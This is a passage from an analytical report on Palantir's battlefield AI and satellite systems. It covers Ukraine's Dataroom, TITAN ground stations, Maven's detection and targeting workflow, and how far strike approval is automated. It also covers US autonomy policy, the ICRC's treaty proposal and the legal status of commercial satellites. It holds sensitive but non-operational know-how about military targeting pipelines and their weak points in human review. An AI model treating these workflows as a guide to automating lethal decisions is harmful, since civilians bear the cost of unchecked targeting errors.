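In January 2026, Palantir and Ukraine's state defence-technology organisation Brave1 launched the Dataroom, a secure environment in which Ukrainian companies can train and test their models on real battlefield data (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). Its first project is to detect and intercept enemy drones (Lunden, 2026, *Palantir and Ukraine’s Brave1 have built a new AI “Dataroom”*). Models from the Dataroom may end up on interceptor drones, the kind of device Edge AI is for, but there is no public evidence that Ukraine uses Edge AI to run them.

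Fedorov, by then defence minister, gave a broader list of uses when Karp visited in May, including detailed analysis of air attacks, AI for processing large volumes of intelligence, and help with planning strikes deep inside Russia, according to Meduza's *Palantir CEO visits Kyiv* (2026). The intelligence work could well involve satellite images. Fedorov is well informed, but he now has a financial tie to Karp. *Fired Ukraine defense chief Fedorov launches defense-tech company with Palantir CEO backing* (Murdoch, 2026) reports that in September, after losing his post, he announced a defence technology company with Karp as its first major investor. The investment came almost four years after he praised Palantir to Ignatius, so it casts more doubt on his 2026 statements than on that earlier praise.

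### Satellite images sent straight to soldiers

The clearest recent account of Ukrainian soldiers ordering satellite images themselves involves Vantor, the American imaging company formerly called Maxar Intelligence, rather than Palantir. SpaceNews (2026) reported in May that Ukrainian forces had used handheld devices to task Vantor's satellites in an experiment. The Wall Street Journal followed on 4 June with details of small-team missions over the previous six months. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Shortens Kill Chain by 90 Percent Using Direct-to-Soldier Satellite Images* summarises them.

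Vantor's images reached a soldier's phone, tablet or laptop in as little as 15 minutes because they did not go through a central review in Kyiv, which could take hours or days. In one mission, soldiers compared new and old pictures of a former agricultural site, noticed fresh tyre tracks consistent with military vehicles, and concluded that Russia was using it as an ammunition depot. Ukraine's Brigade 422 then destroyed it with drones. Vantor's coordinates are accurate to within 5 metres, which is close enough for a 50-kilogram explosive.

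Technology providers and participants told the Journal that the method cut the time needed to locate and hit a target by up to 90%. This is a best-case estimate from people who had helped to build or test the system.

The 15-minute figure is also a best case, and appears to exclude the wait for one of Vantor's ten satellites to pass overhead. In its Skykit brochure, Palantir promises an image in under two hours from capture. That is an upper limit, so the two figures do not show that Vantor is eight times faster. The evidence for the two systems also differs, since soldiers used Vantor's in a war and described the results to reporters, while Palantir's artillery example may be fictional.

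Much of the time saved in Ukraine came from removing the review. Faster ordering through MetaConstellation would have helped far less if the images had then waited a day in Kyiv. However, former intelligence officials warned the Journal that soldiers are more likely to act on wrong information without the review.

Vantor's partners were the Dutch company Bravo1Alpha, the American company Persistent Systems and the Ukrainian defence firm Burevii. Palantir is not known to have taken part in the trials. The Journal called the trials the first known case of unclassified commercial images going directly to soldiers to guide decisions in combat. If that is right, the soldiers with tablets in Ignatius's column probably got their images through a headquarters, and any Skykits in Ukraine either did not deliver satellite images directly to the front or did so without the Journal learning of it.

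### The US Army's TITAN ground stations

Outside Ukraine, the most substantial confirmed order is for the Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node, or TITAN, a truck-mounted station that gathers data from satellites, aircraft, drones and ground sensors and turns it into suggested targets for long-range weapons. In March 2024, the US Army gave Palantir a $178.4 million agreement for ten prototypes (Nesaw, 2024, *Army Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node (TITAN) Ground Station Prototype*). In September 2026, the Army moved to production and ordered eight more for $192 million, with $127 million going to Palantir and $65 million to the defence manufacturer Anduril, according to Military Times (2026).

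That comes to $24 million per station, including equipment integration. Four will be the Advanced version, which is mounted on a medium truck and has more room for antennas and computers. The other four will be the lighter, more mobile Basic version. The Army expects all eight within 18 months. Palantir supplies the software and oversees manufacturing, while Anduril builds the vehicle-mounted hardware, including its power and cooling. L3Harris leads communications integration, which must handle eight network connections at once, according to L3Harris' *Target Earlier, Fire Faster* (2025).

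The Army has tested TITAN more than Palantir's published material shows for any of its satellite products. DefenseScoop's *Army’s TITAN platform moving into production phase* reports that soldiers have given feedback on prototypes for four years and that the Army tried the system in an exercise in the Mojave desert in 2026. Officials said that in the exercise it combined images and intercepted signals and passed targets to units that could strike them. They gave no error rate or times, and were vague about what still needed work.

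None of this confirms that TITAN contains MetaConstellation, Edge AI or Skykit. Palantir's announcement, carried in IC News' *Palantir to Deliver TITANs to Army*, describes a station with access to space sensors and AI but names none of the three. Access to a satellite's data does not necessarily include the ability to order new commercial images, which is MetaConstellation's main function. TITAN's onboard AI does similar work to Edge AI, but L3Harris presents the Sensor Inference Platform, the Palantir software that most resembles Edge AI, as a separate project "Beyond TITAN". Data Center Dynamics also describes Skykit as a separate product.

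### Secret data on field hardware

The system in Kyiv had fewer sensors than the one abroad partly because of classification rules. American units face a similar problem when they want to use secret intelligence on a computer in a vehicle. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the US military's networks, decides which commercial cloud services may hold such data. Its Impact Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information, and Impact Level 6 covers information classified up to Secret. Palantir (2022) announced Level 6 authorisation for its cloud service in October 2022, when the only other companies that had it were Microsoft and Amazon.

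In February 2026, the agency extended both authorisations to PFCS Forward, a version of the service that runs on a customer's own hardware, which can be anything from a data centre to a small computer in a vehicle. Palantir says each customer can reuse the same security documents across devices. The authorisations are provisional, and each customer must still approve its own installation, so they are not evidence that any particular unit is using the software in the field. They are American approvals and do not give Ukraine access to US secrets.

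The announcement names Gotham, Foundry, AIP, Apollo and their underlying infrastructure, Rubix, but not MetaConstellation, Edge AI or Skykit. It may still cover ordering satellite images, because SoftwareOne's listing from early 2026 describes satellite tasking as a feature of Gotham. There is less evidence that it covers Edge AI or Skykit. A Skykit laptop might qualify as a small field computer, and Edge AI might run alongside the named platforms, but Palantir has said neither.

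## Which steps are automated and who decides

"Autonomy" covers four decisions between a satellite and a strike: where to point a sensor, what an image shows, what to propose as a target, and whether to attack it. The consequences of a bad decision can range from a wasted satellite image to civilian deaths. Palantir's software plays a part in all four decisions, but how much a person decides varies.

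### Where to point a sensor

Of all the steps, ordering images is the one Palantir most openly offers to run without a person. SoftwareOne's listing for Gotham advertises "autonomous tasking" of drones and satellites, which can follow either AI-driven rules or manual input "for human-in-the-loop control", meaning that a person must approve a step before the system carries it out. This wording suggests that a person approves each order only in manual mode. With a rule, someone decides once, in advance, and the software then places the orders.

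The listing gives no example of a rule. A navy might set a rule to order a radar image of any spot where a satellite picks up a ship's radar but no ship has reported its position. The software could then place dozens of orders a day without anyone's approval, so the navy would probably want a spending limit.

An unnecessary image does little harm, but the rules for ordering images also determine which places nobody watches. If the software keeps ordering images of places where it has already detected something, it will find more targets there and miss what is happening elsewhere.

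### What an image shows

The best public account of how people check a model's detections is about the Maven Smart System, the US military's targeting and intelligence software, which runs on Palantir's platform. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, computer-vision models label possible targets in satellite and drone feeds, and the user sees each one in a yellow box. Analysts are still responsible for confirming or rejecting the labels, which the software lets them do quickly.

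Analysts can't look at every image. In 2022, Maxar's chief technology officer told CSIS that one person would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. In practice, people therefore mainly check what the model has marked. This lets them remove false labels, but they will not notice a tank that the model missed in an image nobody opened.

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven date from 2024. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The training data emphasised deserts, and the success rate dropped in other terrain. CSIS says Maven has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no new accuracy rate. Planet's 80% figure for aeroplanes, from March 2026, is more recent, but it comes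 from a different model and a single picture.

Even the 2024 model could have been worth using. If both figures are the share of objects found, analysts with time for only half the images would find 42% of all the objects, while a model that searched every image would find 60%. The analysts would do better only if they searched more than about 71% of the images. This calculation leaves out false alarms, which matter more when someone intends to shoot at the objects.

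### What to propose as a target

Once a user selects a detection, Maven can rank the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems and that people moved detections between them by hand.

CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and about 20 people, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Speed and staffing do not measure how many targets were correct.

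Here a person chooses from options that the software has drawn up. The three criteria CSIS names all concern the weapon, so officers still have to judge whether the object is a lawful target and who lives next to it. Maven gives them some help by outlining schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue on its map, but this protects a school only if someone has put it on the map and kept the entry up to date.

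### Whether to strike

In May 2026, Palantir representatives told Janes that a customer can automate the last step to the point where a person approves the target and the system passes the order from the sensor to the weapon (Rozouvan, *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*). In trials, a soldier on the ground approved target information and sent it on by phone or tablet.

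One representative also gave the example of a message sent to an aircraft's fire-control computer over Link 16, a military data network used by NATO. The pilot would only need to confirm the attack by releasing the missile. The pilot could still refuse, but unless the aircraft's own sensors showed the target, the pilot would be relying on whoever had approved it earlier, who might be the only person to have looked at the evidence.

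Polly Scully, Palantir's UK defence lead, told Janes that a human remains in the loop but that the system can adapt to how far a military "wants to automate targeting", within the law. Louis Mosley, who heads Palantir in the UK and Europe, told the BBC in an interview reprinted by MyJoyOnline that there was "always a human in the loop", then added, "That's the current set-up." The BBC asked about commanders under time pressure who might order their officers to rubber-stamp Maven's output. Mosley replied that military customers decide who may make which decision, and that this was "not our role".

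So "always" describes the customers' current rules, not a limit that Palantir builds into its software. There is a good argument for leaving those rules to governments, since voters can remove a government but not a software company's executives. But Palantir still has some influence over how carefully officers check targets, because it designs the screen on which they approve them. An officer will probably check less carefully if the approval button is beside a small picture than if the full image opens first.

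### Speed and the time to check

Supporters of automation mostly cite its speed. CSIS says that in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times as many as it could have struck before. Shyam Sankar, now Palantir's chief technology officer, called it the first large-scale combat operation really driven by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said AI lets leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

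CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* adds two arguments for automation, drawn largely from drone warfare. Jamming, terrain or distance can cut a drone's link to its operator, and most drones are useless without it. Automation can also keep people away from danger. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members involved 155 aircraft. Both arguments are good reasons to run detection models on a drone, but much weaker reasons to shorten the review of a satellite image at a headquarters that has a good connection and isn't under fire.

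Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, told the BBC that the emphasis on speed and scale leaves very little time to verify that targets aren't civilian. She also said that people who hand much of their critical thinking to software come to rely on it. Sara Jacobs, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said that AI tools can fail in subtle ways and that operators still trust them too much.

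Critics have blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths in Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The worst known case is the bombing of a primary school in Minab on the first day of the war, which killed more than 170 people, most of them students. The New York Times reported that an ongoing US investigation had found the United States responsible. Pentagon officials have been asked whether Maven or another AI tool picked out the school, but public reporting does not establish that one did.

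A rate of a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, does not by itself show that the checks were careless, because many teams can work at once. Even a cell of 20 people, all working around the clock, would have about 29 minutes of one person's time for each target. Planners had also probably prepared much of the first day's list before the war, since the Arms Control Association cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, a much lower average of about 340 a day.

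How often reviewers reject a suggestion would be better evidence, but still ambiguous. An officer who approves 999 targets out of 1,000 may be using an excellent system or may have stopped checking. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into the scans and counting how many the screeners catch. An army could similarly plant false targets in an exercise. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have published such a test of Maven.

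### Approving a target without the picture

Checking is even harder if Edge AI is in its metadata-only mode. Suppose a drone's model examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. It finds 90 of the launchers and mistakes 2% of the other vehicles for launchers, which adds 198 false alarms. Only 90 of its 288 detections, or about 31%, are correct.

A person who sees the images could reject many of the false alarms. If they are given only the word "launcher" and a position, they can check whether friendly troops or a hospital are nearby but cannot tell a launcher from a lorry carrying pipes, so approving the target mostly means trusting the model. Thumbnails like those NewSat-27 made over Tartus help a person identify the object but may leave out nearby buildings, such as a clinic across the road.

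Even over a slow link of 64 kilobits per second, a device can send a wider picture of 50 kilobytes in about six seconds. It could therefore send coordinates for everything it finds and a picture only for the few objects that someone may attack. Palantir's sample workflow for the US Navy, in which a person confirms or rejects a still image, is close to this. A weak connection is therefore seldom a good reason to approve a strike on a target without seeing it, unless the link fails completely or even a short transmission would reveal the device.

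### American policy and the Red Cross proposal

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets US policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. It also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

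The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explained this about the 2012 version, and it is still true of the 2023 revision. A military organisation that wants to develop such a weapon must pass a demanding senior review or qualify for an exemption.

In the arrangement Palantir described to Janes, a person approves each target, so the system would probably not count as autonomous. If a customer removed that approval, the software and weapon together would fit the definition. But people usually apply the definition to the drone or missile rather than to the software that directs it, so *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the directive explicitly cover targeting software. The change from semi-autonomous to autonomous can also be very small. Some weapons can already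 operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to speed up AI adoption while keeping systems controllable. A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid revision, asking how the department would limit the dangers if it shortened testing or curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over force (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear from public reporting whether the department has issued a new version.

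The bill that the Senate panel approved would define human judgment in more detail. Systems would have to let operators supervise and stop them, give those operators adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind each target. A device that sent only coordinates and then deleted its images could have trouble meeting the last two requirements. The Pentagon is expanding its use of uncrewed systems. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it plans for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operating capability by October 2027.

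The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Its *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* defines these as weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. In its position paper, the ICRC (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and those meant to attack people directly. Armed forces could use other autonomous weapons only under limits on targets, duration, area and scale, in places without civilians, and with a human able to step in or switch them off.

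The ICRC (2026) proposed, for talks that began in August, that autonomous weapons be allowed to attack only objects that are military by nature. They could attack a tank but not a farm building where an army stores ammunition, because the building is military only by use. A detection model can recognise a tank by its shape, but a person usually has to work out what a building is for.

The expert group at those talks adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to delegates. The report was meant to inform a review conference in November, where the UN and the ICRC wanted states to move towards binding rules.

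### Dependence on private companies

The AI company Anthropic, whose language models have been supplied to Maven through Palantir's platform, has tried to limit how the military uses its product. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded contract terms allowing "any lawful use" and the removal of restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Anthropic refused. According to CSIS, the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which requires vendors to remove its model Claude from their Pentagon work, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Two of Maven's suppliers thus disagreed about whether a company should set limits on autonomous strikes.

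The dispute also showed how hard it is to replace a supplier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had relied on a single AI vendor and could not easily start using other models in classified systems. NSPM-11 addresses this by requiring contracts to bar vendors from disabling or degrading critical systems without federal approval, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). *Defining Autonomy* goes further, arguing that the US military should own the software that directs its drones, with private companies building it.

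An American contract rule does little for Ukraine, which depends on foreign companies it cannot command. Scientific American's *How Technology Companies Are Shaping the Ukraine Conflict*, a 2022 opinion article, used SpaceX's Starlink as an example and warned that such companies can change their attitude at short notice. Palantir's Skykit example also uses Starlink. MetaConstellation reduces a customer's dependence on any one image supplier, but if every order goes through Palantir, losing access to its software could cut the customer off from all its image suppliers at once.

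### Whether an enemy may attack the satellites

The companies that supply the images risk having their property become a military objective. Under the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, a civilian object becomes a military objective, regardless of who owns it, if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time.

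The clearest case is an ICEYE radar satellite. In 2022, a Ukrainian charity used surplus donations to buy the right to direct it (Laird, 2026, *Ukraine's "People's Satellite"*). ICEYE kept ownership and physical control, but Ukraine chose what the satellite photographed and used the images for targeting. While that continued, the satellite probably met the test for a military objective. A satellite that takes two pictures a week for an army and otherwise serves farmers and insurers is a harder case. The attacker would also have to weigh the expected harm to civilians, including from debris, so jamming the satellite's downlink would be easier to justify than destroying it.

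MetaConstellation makes these judgments harder because it can spread military orders across many companies' satellites. An enemy would struggle to tell which satellite took a particular image, and could come to suspect all of them. Laird writes that Russian officials and state media increasingly describe commercial operators as participants in the war. Operators and their insurers have to take this political warning into account, even though it is not a legal finding. The satellites' owners would bear most of the loss from an attack, while Palantir could send its customers' orders to the remaining satellites.
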